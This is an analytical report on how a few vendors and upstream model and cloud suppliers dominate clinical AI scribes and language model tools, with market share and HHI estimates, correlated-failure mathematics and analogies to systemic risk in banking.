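# Vendor Concentration in Clinical AI and Systemic Risk to the Health Sector

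## How clinical AI products depend on shared suppliers

Vendor concentration in clinical AI is the degree to which a few companies supply the AI software that hospitals and clinics use in patient care. Two kinds of product account for much of the recent growth. An ambient scribe records a clinical visit and drafts the note for the clinician to check. A clinical language model product summarises records, answers clinical questions, or drafts orders and messages, using a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate new text). A few vendors sell most of these tools, and they may rent their models, speech recognition and computing from even fewer technology companies. If they do, a fault at one of these suppliers could reach many hospitals on the same day, including those that chose rival products.

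AI tools are already common in medical practices in the United States. In early 2026, 72% of physicians who answered a question about AI use reported at least one use in their practice, according to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). The more familiar figure of 81% also counts physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

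### One visit through an ambient scribe

*Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe*, a study of pediatric clinicians, describes how a scribe from Abridge, a specialist vendor, produces a clinical note. After the caregiver consents, the clinician records the conversation on a personal smartphone, which stores nothing and sends the encrypted recording to cloud servers in the United States. There, a commercial speech recognition model transcribes the recording, and commercial large language models turn the transcript into a draft note. After the visit, the clinician opens the vendor's web portal and the electronic health record (EHR), the system in which a provider keeps its patient records, and corrects the draft. The EHR in this case came from Epic, a large American supplier.

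The main point of Kuhn (2026), *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, is that each of these steps works only on the output of the step before. After the microphone converts the sound in the room to digital data, no later step has access to the visit itself. If the clinician sees a rash but doesn't mention it aloud, the system has no record of it. Speech recognition picks a sequence of words that fits both the sound and the patterns in its training data, and further processing assigns the words to speakers. An error in assigning speakers can turn a clinician's question into a patient's statement. The language model then writes from the transcript and formatting instructions, and its text is fluent even when the transcript is wrong.

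A user of Hyperscribe, a tool built into Canvas Medical's electronic health record, complained that a note had attributed a father's psychiatric problems to his daughter, the patient. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) traced the error to vague instructions about who was speaking. The team rewrote the instructions and switched speech recognition suppliers.

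The clinician's review is the last check. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* calls for users to approve the output before any further use. It also treats a direct connection to the patient record as essential, partly because copying and pasting can put a note in the wrong record. This connection normally makes filing safer, but it also means the scribe needs a working EHR to file the note.

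The supplier of each step varies considerably. Epic divides the work with Microsoft. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic unveils AI solutions for clinicians, patients and RCM* reported that when Epic announced its own scribe in August 2025, it planned for its mobile apps to record the visit, Microsoft's Dragon technology to transcribe it and Epic to write the note. A company spokesperson described the same split in Digital Health News' *Epic announces the launch of native AI charting tool* (2025). Microsoft also sells a competing scribe, Dragon Copilot, so a hospital that switches from Microsoft's product to Epic's may still depend on Microsoft for the transcript.

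A hospital that builds its own scribe may still depend on an outside supplier. Singapore General Hospital developed Note Buddy, which relied on OpenAI's GPT-4o to handle consultations in several languages, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*. The open-source scribe in *Berta* (2026), which grew out of a deployment at Alberta Health Services in Canada, allows more independence because it can run on a single workstation, although an institution may also run it in a commercial cloud.

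### From drafting notes to drafting orders

Physicians use language models for more than note-taking. In the AMA survey, the most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care (39%). Physicians also used AI for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%), summarising charts (28%), drafting replies to patients' messages (19%) and help with diagnosis (17%).

Some of these products reach clinicians without going through a hospital's purchasing office, so a hospital that counted only its own contracts would miss its dependence on them. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a free tool for physicians, nurse practitioners and pharmacists. OpenEvidence, a service that answers medical questions, estimates that 40% of US doctors use it daily, according to the AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*.

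Scribes are also taking on the work of the other products. Epic released its AI Charting feature in February 2026, and the first version both drafted the note and queued up orders from the conversation. According to Microsoft's *Unify. Simplify. Scale* (2026), Dragon Copilot suggests more specific diagnosis codes, answers clinical questions with citations, and can host partners' decision-support tools. In August 2026, Oracle added billing-code suggestions and chart summaries to its scribes, which had recently gained automated order creation (Oracle, 2026). Two days earlier, *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) reported that Abridge was extending a decision-support agent with access to the patient's chart to all 300-plus systems.

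The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has tried to clarify which of these products count as medical devices. Its guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), gives nine worked examples, ranging from a plain transcript to a tool that orders tests without a clinician's confirmation. The medical device rules cover products that suggest diagnoses, but not those that transcribe, summarise, draft letters or match codes to terms spoken aloud. The MHRA also observes that these tools are increasingly built on general-purpose language models, whose flexibility lets manufacturers add more complex functions quickly.

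This widening matters for systemic risk because the harm a failure can cause depends on what the tool does. Clinicians can type their own notes if a note-taking tool stops working, but if a tool that proposes orders starts proposing wrong ones, a hurried clinician could approve one and change the patient's treatment.

### The supply layers

The companies behind one visit fall into five layers. The fourth row below covers foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models on which other companies build products. Companies in the last two rows are upstream providers, which supply the application vendor and may have no contract with the hospital.

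| Layer | What it contributes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The visit, the review and the signature | Singapore General Hospital |
| EHR | The patient record, and the screen where most clinical AI appears | Epic, Oracle Health, Canvas Medical |
| Application vendor | The scribe or other clinical product | Abridge, Ambience, Microsoft |
| Foundation model and speech recognition | Transcription and generated text | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft |
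| Cloud | Servers and storage | Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services |

A single company can occupy more than one row. Microsoft sells a scribe, supplies transcription technology to Epic and owns the cloud on which Dragon Copilot runs. OpenAI (2026) sells ChatGPT for Healthcare directly to hospitals and also rents its models to application vendors, naming Abridge and Ambience as customers. Its statement that these rented models power "much of today's healthcare ecosystem" is a sales claim and gives no market share figure. Regulators worry about this arrangement because two competing scribes can depend on the same supplier.

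The *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US industry body, warns that healthcare providers are often unaware of AI components that reach them through subcontractors, offshore developers and open-source software.

Hyperscribe's own test results show how much the lower layers affect quality. Shah and colleagues compared seven versions of the tool on 823 cases, scoring the notes against criteria that clinicians had written. The first four versions, which differed in prompts and data structure, all had median scores of about 84%. The fifth used newer foundation models and reached 94.7%. The team ran every version on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is good evidence that a vendor can build a product to work with either. The improvement also suggests that an upstream change can change quality for every customer at once. In this case quality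 rose, and the vendor tested the change before release.

### Concentration, exposure and systemic risk

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the market shares:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of firm $i$ in percentage points and $n$ is the number of firms. The index runs from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. If three scribe vendors hold 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the HHI is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Because shares are squared, the largest vendor accounts for about two thirds of the index even though it holds only half the market.

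Suppose that the two larger vendors build on one foundation model and the smallest builds on another. The models' shares are then 80% and 20%, and the HHI for the model layer is 6,400 + 400 = 6,800. If both models run in the same cloud, the HHI for the cloud layer is 10,000. The vendor-level HHI does not reflect these shared suppliers, so it understates how much the hospitals have in common.

Market concentration is distinct from correlated exposure, which is the degree to which the same event would harm many providers because they share a supplier. Such an event is called a common-mode failure, a single fault that disables or degrades a product for many users at once. Systemic risk is the risk that such a failure impairs care across many providers. A concentrated market may carry little systemic risk if substitutability is high, meaning that users can quickly and fully replace a failed supplier,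 including with manual work. For example, if every clinician could go back to typing notes within minutes and without harm to patients, a nationwide failure of a monopoly AI scribe might cause little disruption.

*Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (*Future Internet*, 2026) defines systemic healthcare AI risk more broadly, as harm to patients or populations that arises when AI-related failures spread through several interacting pathways, so that no single local malfunction explains the result. These pathways are structural (such as market concentration), organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. The article distinguishes this risk from financial contagion, in which one firm's losses bring down the next. With healthcare AI, hospitals fail together because they have the same technology installed.

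The main evidence comes from two older cases, neither involving a language model. The first is a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that had partly learned to recognise which hospital an image came from. Its accuracy score (the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.931 on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data and 0.815 on images from elsewhere. The second is Epic's sepsis prediction model, which many US hospitals received through their EHR. Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, where it scored 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in internal reports. It identified a third of sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations.

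Only the sepsis model is an example of a shared supplier, and the test covered one health system. It is reasonable to infer that other hospitals using the same model had the same weakness, but the Michigan figures do not measure this or any harm to patients. Patients still received timely antibiotics in 1,030 of the 1,709 sepsis hospitalisations that the model missed, because clinicians were not relying on the alert alone. The article does not estimate a national burden.

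The article derives five properties of systemic healthcare AI risk from the two cases. Whole populations are exposed, failures spread through shared infrastructure, and some patients and institutions are more vulnerable than others. Failures are recognized late, and responding to them takes more coordination than a single institution can provide.

### Four ways a shared supplier can fail its users

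An outage is the easiest failure to notice because the service stops and clinicians switch to a downtime procedure, the manual routine for when a system is unavailable. NHS England lists system unavailability, failed integration and data loss among the technical risks of scribes. How far an outage spreads depends on which layer fails. A vendor's failure stops service for its own customers, a cloud failure may stop several vendors at once, and an EHR failure leaves even a working scribe with nowhere to file the note. Software can recover from small faults by retrying, but this doesn't help when a supplier stays down. In Hyperscribe's tests, 6.6% of attempts to write a note hit at least one error, mostly badly formatted model output, and automatic retries raised completion to 99.6%.

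During a security compromise, a supplier's service may keep running while an attacker copies data, alters it or uses the supplier's connections to reach customers. Scribe vendors are attractive targets because they may hold recordings, transcripts and discarded drafts that, as Kuhn points out, can persist outside the clinical record. A break-in at one vendor could expose the data of patients at many providers. It can also lead to an outage if hospitals cut the connection before they know how far the attacker got.

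Shared errors are harder to notice because the product still works and the notes look normal, even as the same kind of mistake appears in many places. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. They also showed that this rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Two of the three products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations, where none could have happened, so competing scribes can evidently make the same mistake. However, Fox and colleagues had no version identifiers for the products, and the match could come from a shared model or simply from the convention of including an examination section in clinical notes.

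A supplier may also withdraw its service for legal or commercial reasons. It might go bankrupt, drop a product line, lose a dispute or retire a model. Regulation can also force a withdrawal, since under the MHRA guidance a manufacturer whose scribe acquires a medical purpose must meet the device rules to keep selling it. In the United States, vendors that handle patient data through OpenAI's models can apply for a special contract under the health privacy law HIPAA, and if that contract ended, they could lose the service even while every server was still running. Unlike an outage, a withdrawal will often come with notice, but the service may never return, and the hospital or vendor then has to find, test and connect a replacement. NHS England's advice to buy systems that allow data to move elsewhere is aimed at that problem.

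The preparedness framework in *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* fits some of these four better than others. It borrows three tiers from public health. In the first, before deployment, independent teams test a model at several sites, and buyers write transparency and rollback terms into contracts. In the second, after deployment, hospitals pool performance data and incident reports, and agree in advance on thresholds for pausing a tool. The third applies after harm occurs and covers investigating the cause, returning to a safe earlier state, helping affected patients and sharing lessons with other sites.

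In both of the article's cases, a model kept running while it was wrong. The middle tier is best suited to this kind of failure because no single hospital sees enough to recognise the pattern. Hospitals can tell that an AI scribe is down without a surveillance network. For outages and withdrawals, the useful measures are fallback arrangements and contract terms, and rollback may be impossible if the upstream provider has already retired the older model. The article proposes shared observatories for monitoring, but leaves their cost, feasibility and legal basis to later work.

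## Theory of shared suppliers and worst-case harm

A simple way to calculate risk is to multiply the probability of a loss by its size. Böhme, Laube and Riek (2019) point out in *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* that this calculation treats many separate losses the same as many losses from a single event. The difference matters when hospitals move from separate suppliers to a common one, because the average number of failures may not change, but far more of them can happen on the same day.

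### The same average with a different worst day

Suppose each of $n$ hospitals has probability $p$ of failing on a given day, where failing means losing a system it needs to treat patients normally. Let $X_i$ be 1 if hospital $i$ fails and 0 if it doesn't, and let $X$ be the number of hospitals that fail. The expected value of $X$ is $np$ whether or not the hospitals have anything in common, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

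The variance, which measures how far the total strays from its average, does depend on what they have in common. Each hospital contributes its own variance, $p(1-p)$. Each pair also contributes a covariance, which is $r\,p(1-p)$ if $r$ is the correlation between the two hospitals' failures. Counting each pair in both orders gives $n(n-1)$ covariances, so

$$\text{Var}(X) = np(1-p) + n(n-1)\,r\,p(1-p) = np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

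For 1,000 hospitals that each have a 1% daily chance of failure, the expected number of failures per day is 10, whatever the correlation. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 3 if the hospitals fail independently, 32 if $r = 0.1$, and 99.5 if they all depend on one supplier and always fail together. Even a weak correlation matters because the formula multiplies it by 999.

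If 1,000 hospitals each fail on one day in 100 and their failures are independent, 30 or more would be down on the same day about once in 13,000 years. With a single shared supplier, all 1,000 fail together on one day in 100, and none fail on the other 99. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) shows the same pattern in loans, where correlation makes both very large and very small numbers of defaults more likely. A shared supplier can therefore go months without a failure, while at least one of 1,000 independent hospitals would fail almost every day.

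Adding more hospitals doesn't remove the shared part of the risk. If failures are independent, the standard deviation of the share of hospitals that fail is 0.3% with 1,000 hospitals and 0.1% with 10,000. At $r = 0.1$, it is about 3% in both cases. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this reasoning to foundation models. A fault in a shared model doesn't average out across users as faults in separate models do.

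The variance also has a direct link to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. If suppliers fail independently of one another, and each failure stops all of that supplier's customers, the standard deviation is

$$n\sqrt{p(1-p)\times\frac{\text{HHI}}{10{,}000}}$$

The three scribe vendors in the earlier example, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, rely on two foundation models and one cloud. With 1,000 customers in total and a 1% daily chance of failure, the number of customers who lose service each day has a standard deviation of 61 if failures start with the vendors, 82 if they start with the models and 99.5 if they start with the cloud.

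Two groups of hospitals with the same average failure rate and the same variance can still have very different worst days. Suppose that ten suppliers serve 100 hospitals each and fail independently, each on 1% of days. The number of hospitals down per day has a standard deviation of about 32, and 300 or more are down on the same day about once in 24 years. Suppose instead that the hospitals run separate systems with one common component, which brings down all 1,000 of them on about one day in 1,000. If the separate systems each fail independently on 0.9% of the other days, each hospital's failure rate is still 1% and the standard deviation is still about 32, but all 1,000 hospitals go down together about once every three years.

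*Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019) found a similarly wide range for a portfolio of 100 loans, each with a 26.6% chance of default and a correlation of one sixth between any two. The number of defaults at the 99th percentile could be anywhere from 38 to 100. A regulator who knew only $p$ and $r$ would face the same uncertainty about hospitals, and would also need to know which hospitals share each supplier.

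### When a larger supplier is more reliable

These examples keep $p$ fixed, but $p$ may well fall when hospitals move to a large supplier. A company with thousands of customers can pay for a round-the-clock security team and spare data centres, and it can fix a flaw once for everyone. A small rural hospital can't match that. *Community Cloud Computing* (2009) counted better uptime as an advantage of the cloud over a business's own infrastructure, although it warned that people often overlook how cloud customers lose service at the same time.

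A single product may also be easier to inspect. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that discrimination and other faults can be easier to find and remove when all decisions come from one algorithm. Hospitals with separate suppliers also aren't fully independent, since they may run the same operating system or security software. Realistically, then, replacing a shared supplier with separate ones would leave some correlation between hospitals and raise $p$.

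Suppose that the shared supplier is twice as reliable as the separate systems it replaces:

| Measure, for 1,000 hospitals | Independent systems, $p$ = 1% | Shared supplier, $p$ = 1% | Shared supplier, $p$ = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 99.5 | 70.5 |
| Days when all hospitals fail | Practically never | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| Failures on the worst day in ten years | About 23 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

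Halving $p$ halves the expected number of failures and makes total failure half as common. The standard deviation falls by about 29%, but it is still more than 20 times that of the independent systems. The size of the worst day doesn't change. The supplier would have to be about 1,000 times as reliable as the independent systems to match their standard deviation, failing once in roughly 277 years.

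That is a very demanding standard, and matching the standard deviation may not be the right goal. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) describes a simplified model from 2022 in which outsourcing makes the whole financial system more resilient only if cloud providers are "significantly more resilient" than individual firms. How much more resilient a supplier must be depends on whether each failure does more harm when others happen at the same time. If a hospital's failure harms its patients equally however many other hospitals have failed, only the average number of failures matters, and a shared supplier that halves that average is the better choice. The case against concentration is much stronger if a failure does more harm when other hospitals are also down.

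### When a more accurate algorithm lowers overall welfare

A shared algorithm can also do harm while working normally. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, known as algorithmic monoculture, a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse decisions overall.

In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each candidate has a true value, but the firms see only imperfect rankings. Each firm can get its ranking from its own human evaluator or from an algorithm available to both. The human evaluators are equally accurate and make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available, and welfare is the total true value of the two people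 hired.

If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator, it would get that evaluator's first choice whenever the other firm had hired someone else. The result depends on two conditions. One is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings $\pi$ and $\sigma$ disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in a ranking is better on average than the second choice:

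$$\mathbb{E}[\pi_1 - \pi_2 \mid \pi_1 \neq \sigma_1] > 0$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the true values of the candidates that $\pi$ ranks first and second. The other condition is that the second firm does better on average when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking, since this leaves better candidates in the pool.

The proof gradually raises the algorithm's accuracy. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own human evaluator when the two are equally accurate and prefers the algorithm when it is nearly perfect, so at some accuracy in between the firm is indifferent. At that point, a firm gains nothing by being the only one to switch to a human evaluator, but if both switched, both would gain because each would face a weaker rival. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than that, each firm prefers it whatever its rival does, yet both would still be better off if neither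 used it. Economists compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows down every driver.

The loss may be small. In one example with three candidates, welfare was about 4% lower than with human evaluators. In another with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard ranking model, sharing the algorithm made no difference.

The model fits most clinical AI poorly because it depends on firms competing for candidates whom only one of them can hire, whereas a hospital loses nothing when another hospital makes the same correct diagnosis. It fits better where patients compete for a limited number of places, such as specialist appointments. The model leaves out breakdowns, so it isn't evidence about outages.

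The original model's assumption that human evaluators make independent errors is also doubtful. Hedden and Raghavan, one of whom helped develop the model, point out that people share cultures, biases and information. The same is surely true of doctors who trained on the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. Hedden and Raghavan also report that if firms are free to choose their methods, the best possible welfare is at most twice what the firms achieve, and the gap is usually much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models.

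These reassurances may not carry over to medicine, where a wrong treatment can easily be worse than no treatment. Kleinberg and Raghavan constructed cases in which the best possible welfare was positive but the shared algorithm made it negative. A limit expressed as a ratio is of little use in such cases.

A clinical AI vendor could also reduce errors by combining several models in one product. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulation of hiring from 1,000 candidates, a shared average of many independent rankings did best, followed closely by separate rankings, with a single shared ranking further behind. But hospitals using the combined product would still depend on one vendor, so an outage would affect just as many of them.

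Hedden and Raghavan are most persuaded by the objection that monoculture can impede learning. In their simulations, people repeatedly chose whichever of two options had the better record so far. When everyone shared one record, they failed to identify the better option more often than when separate groups kept their own. Similarly, if one clinical assistant recommended the same drug everywhere, a few unlucky early results with a better drug could lead all the assistant's users to avoid it, although clinical trials provide some protection.

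Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies the chance that several models, each accurate overall, are all wrong about the same person. Retraining on the same data can help if the errors come from random choices during training, but if the data contain no examples of a rare group, only more data will help. For example, a condition that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 patients, but only a 0.7% chance of being absent from a sample of 5,000. A hospital that gets its second opinion from another vendor may therefore gain little if both vendors' models learned from the same data. Experiments on commercial models can measure the size of this gain.

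### How links between hospitals spread a large shock

Research on banks helps explain why harm can rise suddenly. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, modelled banks that lend to one another. A bank that can't repay its debts passes some of its loss on to its lenders, which may then fail themselves. What happens next depends on whether the initial loss is larger than the spare cash of all the banks together:

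$$\epsilon^* = n(a-v)$$

Here $n$ is the number of banks, $a$ is the cash that each bank's investments normally bring in, and $v$ is the amount the bank must first pay to outsiders such as depositors.

Suppose ten banks each have 1 unit of spare cash, so the threshold is 10, and one of them loses 8. If every bank has lent equally to every other, the bank with the loss uses up its own unit and spreads the remaining 7 across nine lenders, each of which loses about 0.8 and survives. If the banks form two separate groups of five, the 7 falls on only four lenders, and all of them fail.

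A loss of 12 reverses the result. In the fully connected network, nine lenders share a loss of 11, about 1.2 each, and all ten banks fail. In the divided network, the five banks in one group fail and the other five are untouched. Acemoglu and colleagues call this behaviour "robust-yet-fragile", a phrase borrowed from Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020) explains that full connection is best if shocks are mostly small, and no connection is best if large shocks are likely.

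Hospitals have similar links because they take one another's patients. When one hospital closes its emergency department, ambulances go to its neighbours, whose spare beds and staff absorb the shock much as spare cash does in the banking model. The failure of a shared supplier, which is not a link of this kind, can cause a shock too large for neighbouring hospitals to absorb and can disable those that would otherwise have helped.

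To see how quickly this can happen, suppose that each of the 1,000 hospitals treats 100 patients a day and has room for 10 more. Suppose also that a failed hospital can treat nobody, which is harsher than reality. If $f$ hospitals fail, the number of patients with nowhere to go is

$$100f - 10(1000-f) = 110f - 10{,}000$$

or zero if the result is negative. Up to 90 failures, every patient gets a place. With 100 failures, 1,000 patients have nowhere to go, and with 200 failures the number is 12,000. Twice as many failed hospitals leave 12 times as many patients without care.

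A supplier can therefore halve the number of hospital failures and still increase the average harm to patients, as an example with invented numbers shows. If hospitals fail independently with $p$ = 1%, practically no patient is ever turned away. With ten suppliers serving 100 hospitals each, an average of about 144 patients a day are turned away. With a single supplier that is twice as reliable, the average is 500 a day, because 100,000 patients go without care one day in every 200. The single supplier would have to be about seven times as reliable as the ten to do no more harm.

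Patients can't travel across a country for a free bed, so the limit is usually the number of beds available nearby. If most hospitals in one city share a supplier, its failure could overwhelm the city's other hospitals even if few hospitals are affected nationally. Emergency departments have had to absorb surges in patients when nearby hospitals were hit by ransomware.

How much of this applies to clinical AI depends on the product. If an ambient scribe fails, going back to typed notes may slow a hospital down, but it doesn't normally force the hospital to send patients elsewhere. The harm should therefore rise roughly in line with the number of hospitals affected. A sudden jump in harm is more likely if the failure also takes down the EHR, or if hospitals have come to depend on AI for orders and triage.

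That dependence may grow. In a model of financial markets, *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) finds that as people lose skills by relying on AI, their own judgment becomes a worse alternative and the monoculture becomes harder to leave. Clinicians who rarely write notes or check drug interactions themselves could likewise struggle more to follow downtime procedures, so clinical AI may become harder to replace than it is now.

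Errors can also spread between AI tools through shared records. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studies financial AI agents that respond to and alter the same market, which allows their errors to build up over time. Similarly, one hospital tool could write a mistake into a patient's record and another could rely on it to suggest an order, unless a clinician caught the mistake first.

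Individual hospitals have little reason to prevent any of this. In their 2013 working paper of the same title, Acemoglu and colleagues found that banks consider how their choices affect their immediate lenders but not the rest of the network. Similarly, a hospital choosing a vendor benefits directly from a lower $p$, while most of the harm from a higher $r$ falls on other hospitals and their patients. The hospital also can't easily find out what $r$ is. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which examines the resilience rules for UK financial firms, argues that no single firm can fully observe how its failures would coincide with those of others. To estimate how bad the worst day could be, a hospital would need to know what all the other hospitals have bought.

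## Market data on scribes and clinical language model products

Epic Showroom, the marketplace where Epic's customers find software from other companies, is the closest thing to a list of what US hospitals have bought. Two Emory University researchers used its records for *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), published in *The American Journal of Managed Care*. They found that by June 2025, 62.6% of US hospitals on Epic's EHR had adopted an ambient scribe, and three products accounted for more than 80% of the installations.

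### How many hospitals have a scribe

The researchers removed duplicates from 9,244 Medicare enrolment records, which left 6,561 hospitals. They used a national hospital survey and Epic's customer list to identify 2,784 of these (42.4%) as Epic hospitals. Showroom listed 12 ambient scribes at the time. Epic let the researchers see which health systems had installed or were installing at least one of these scribes, and they counted every hospital in those systems as an adopter, for a total of 1,744.

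This method probably overstates adoption, because a 20-hospital system that tries a scribe in one clinic adds 20 to the count. But it misses some scribes, such as those that hospitals build themselves and apps that clinicians use outside the EHR. It also covers only Epic's customers. If none of the other 3,777 hospitals had a scribe, the national rate would be 26.6%.

Adjusted for other differences between hospitals, adoption was 70.2% at nonprofit hospitals, 45% at government hospitals and 28.8% at for-profit ones. Adjusted adoption was also higher in metropolitan areas (64.7%, against 54.3% elsewhere) and at hospitals with the most patients per employee (73.1% in the top quarter, against 61.7% in the bottom quarter). The failure of a popular scribe would therefore disproportionately affect hospitals whose staff have the least time to type notes.

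### Access and active use

A hospital can pay for a scribe that few of its clinicians use. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2026) describes an academic health system that gave more than 2,400 clinicians access on a single day in January 2025. A count of licences would have risen by that number the same day, even if no clinician had used the scribe.

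Executives at large health systems put adoption of their scribes at 35% in a 2025 survey for Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, and expected it to reach only 40% over the next three years (Yap, Xiao and colleagues, *2025: The State of AI in Healthcare*, 2025). If the 35% refers to clinicians and applies to the adopting hospitals in the Emory study, only about 22% of clinicians at Epic hospitals would have been using a scribe, about a third of the share of hospitals that had adopted one. This estimate is rough because it combines two different samples.

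Training may be part of the reason. *KLAS Arch Collaborative 2026 Report* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 75% of clinicians lacked guidance on using Epic's AI. KLAS Research, which ran the study, surveys healthcare organisations about the technology they buy.

Whether licences or active use matter more depends on the type of failure. An outage disrupts only the clinicians who rely on the scribe that day, so the number of notes it drafts is the better measure. In a security compromise, an attacker may be able to use a scribe's connection to the EHR even if hardly any clinicians use the product, so the number of connected hospitals is more useful for assessing that risk.

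### Revenue shares and the HHI

The Menlo survey also provides the most detailed estimate of market shares. The polling company Morning Consult questioned more than 700 healthcare executives in August and September 2025, including over 410 at provider organisations. Yap and colleagues combined the answers with their own analysis of company revenues and estimated that US scribe sales came to 600 million dollars in 2025, 2.4 times the previous year's total. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI scribes, by market share* lists the shares:

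| Vendor | Share of 2025 revenue | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 1,089 |
| Abridge | 30% | 900 |
| Ambience | 13% | 169 |
| Suki | 10% | 100 |
| Freed | 4% | 16 |
| Nabla | 4% | 16 |
| Others | 7% | 0 to 49 |

The HHI is therefore between 2,290, if many small firms made the sales listed under "others", and about 2,340, if a single company made them. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding, and scaling them down to 100% would lower the HHI by about 45 points.

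Under their 2023 merger guidelines, US competition authorities presume that a merger is unlawful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800 (JD Supra). The same presumption applies if the HHI rises by more than 100 points and the merged company has more than 30% of the market. The previous guidelines set the HHI threshold at 2,500 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The scribe market's HHI is well above 1,800 but below 2,500.

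The 2023 guidelines still appear to be in force. JD Supra's *Here to Stay?* reports that leaders of both authorities confirmed in February 2025 that they would keep them. The Department of Justice's *Agencies Launch Joint Public Inquiry for Consideration of Guidance on Collaborations* announced a more recent consultation, but it concerns agreements between competitors, not mergers.

An HHI above 1,800 doesn't make an existing market unlawful. It makes further mergers harder to justify. When firms with shares $a$ and $b$ merge, the HHI rises by

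$$(a+b)^2 - a^2 - b^2 = 2ab$$

A merger of Ambience and Suki would add 2 × 13 × 10 = 260 points and trigger the presumption. Suki and Nabla could merge without triggering it, because their merger would add only 80 points.

In at least one merger between scribe companies, Commure, a healthcare software company, bought Augmedix at a valuation of $139 million, according to Sacra's *Abridge vs Ambience vs Freed*. More mergers may follow. Rock Health's *Disrupting the disruptor* reported in 2025 that Abridge was looking for companies to buy, including in clinical decision support. The guidelines would be less of an obstacle to a clinical decision support deal, because Abridge would be adding a different product rather than a competing scribe.

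Menlo's figures need some caution. The firm has invested in two scribe companies, Heidi and Eleos, and in Anthropic, which makes foundation models. Neither scribe company has a named share in the table, so the ranking at the top doesn't obviously favour Menlo's investments. But Yap and colleagues also conclude that start-ups receive 85% of healthcare's spending on generative AI, which suits a firm that invests in start-ups. That share is also hard to reconcile with their other numbers. They put the total at 1.4 billion dollars, so established companies would receive 210 million. Microsoft's scribe alone accounts for 198 million of that, leaving 12 million for all other established companies combined.

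Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that Abridge was earning about $100 million a year in May 2025 and Ambience $30 million, much less than the $180 million and $78 million that Menlo's market shares imply for 2025. Fast growth later in the year could explain some of the gap. If Sacra's two figures replace Menlo's and the other vendors' revenues stay the same, the HHI would be between 2,400 and 2,480, so the market looks concentrated with either set of figures.

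The Emory study supports the same conclusion using installations instead of revenue. Even if its top three products split exactly 80% of installations equally and the other nine split the rest equally, the HHI would be about 2,180. Any less even split would make it higher.

### Why the rankings differ

Microsoft and Abridge lead most rankings, but the sources disagree about who comes next:

| Source | What it counts | Leading suppliers |
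|---|---|---|
| The Emory study | Installations at Epic hospitals, June 2025 | Microsoft, Abridge, ThinkAndor |
| Yap and colleagues | Estimated US revenue, 2025 | Microsoft, Abridge, Ambience |
| HIT Consultant (2025), reporting KLAS data | Products that organisations use or are considering | Microsoft, Abridge, Oracle Health |
| Suki | Practices connected through athenahealth's marketplace | Suki |

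The sources disagree mostly because they cover different EHRs. Oracle sells its scribe to users of its own EHR, so it wouldn't show up in a study of Epic hospitals. Suki has close partnerships with two other EHR companies, athenahealth and Meditech, and KLAS Research found that Suki's customers value these partnerships. They help explain how Suki can hold a tenth of national revenue without reaching the top three at Epic hospitals.

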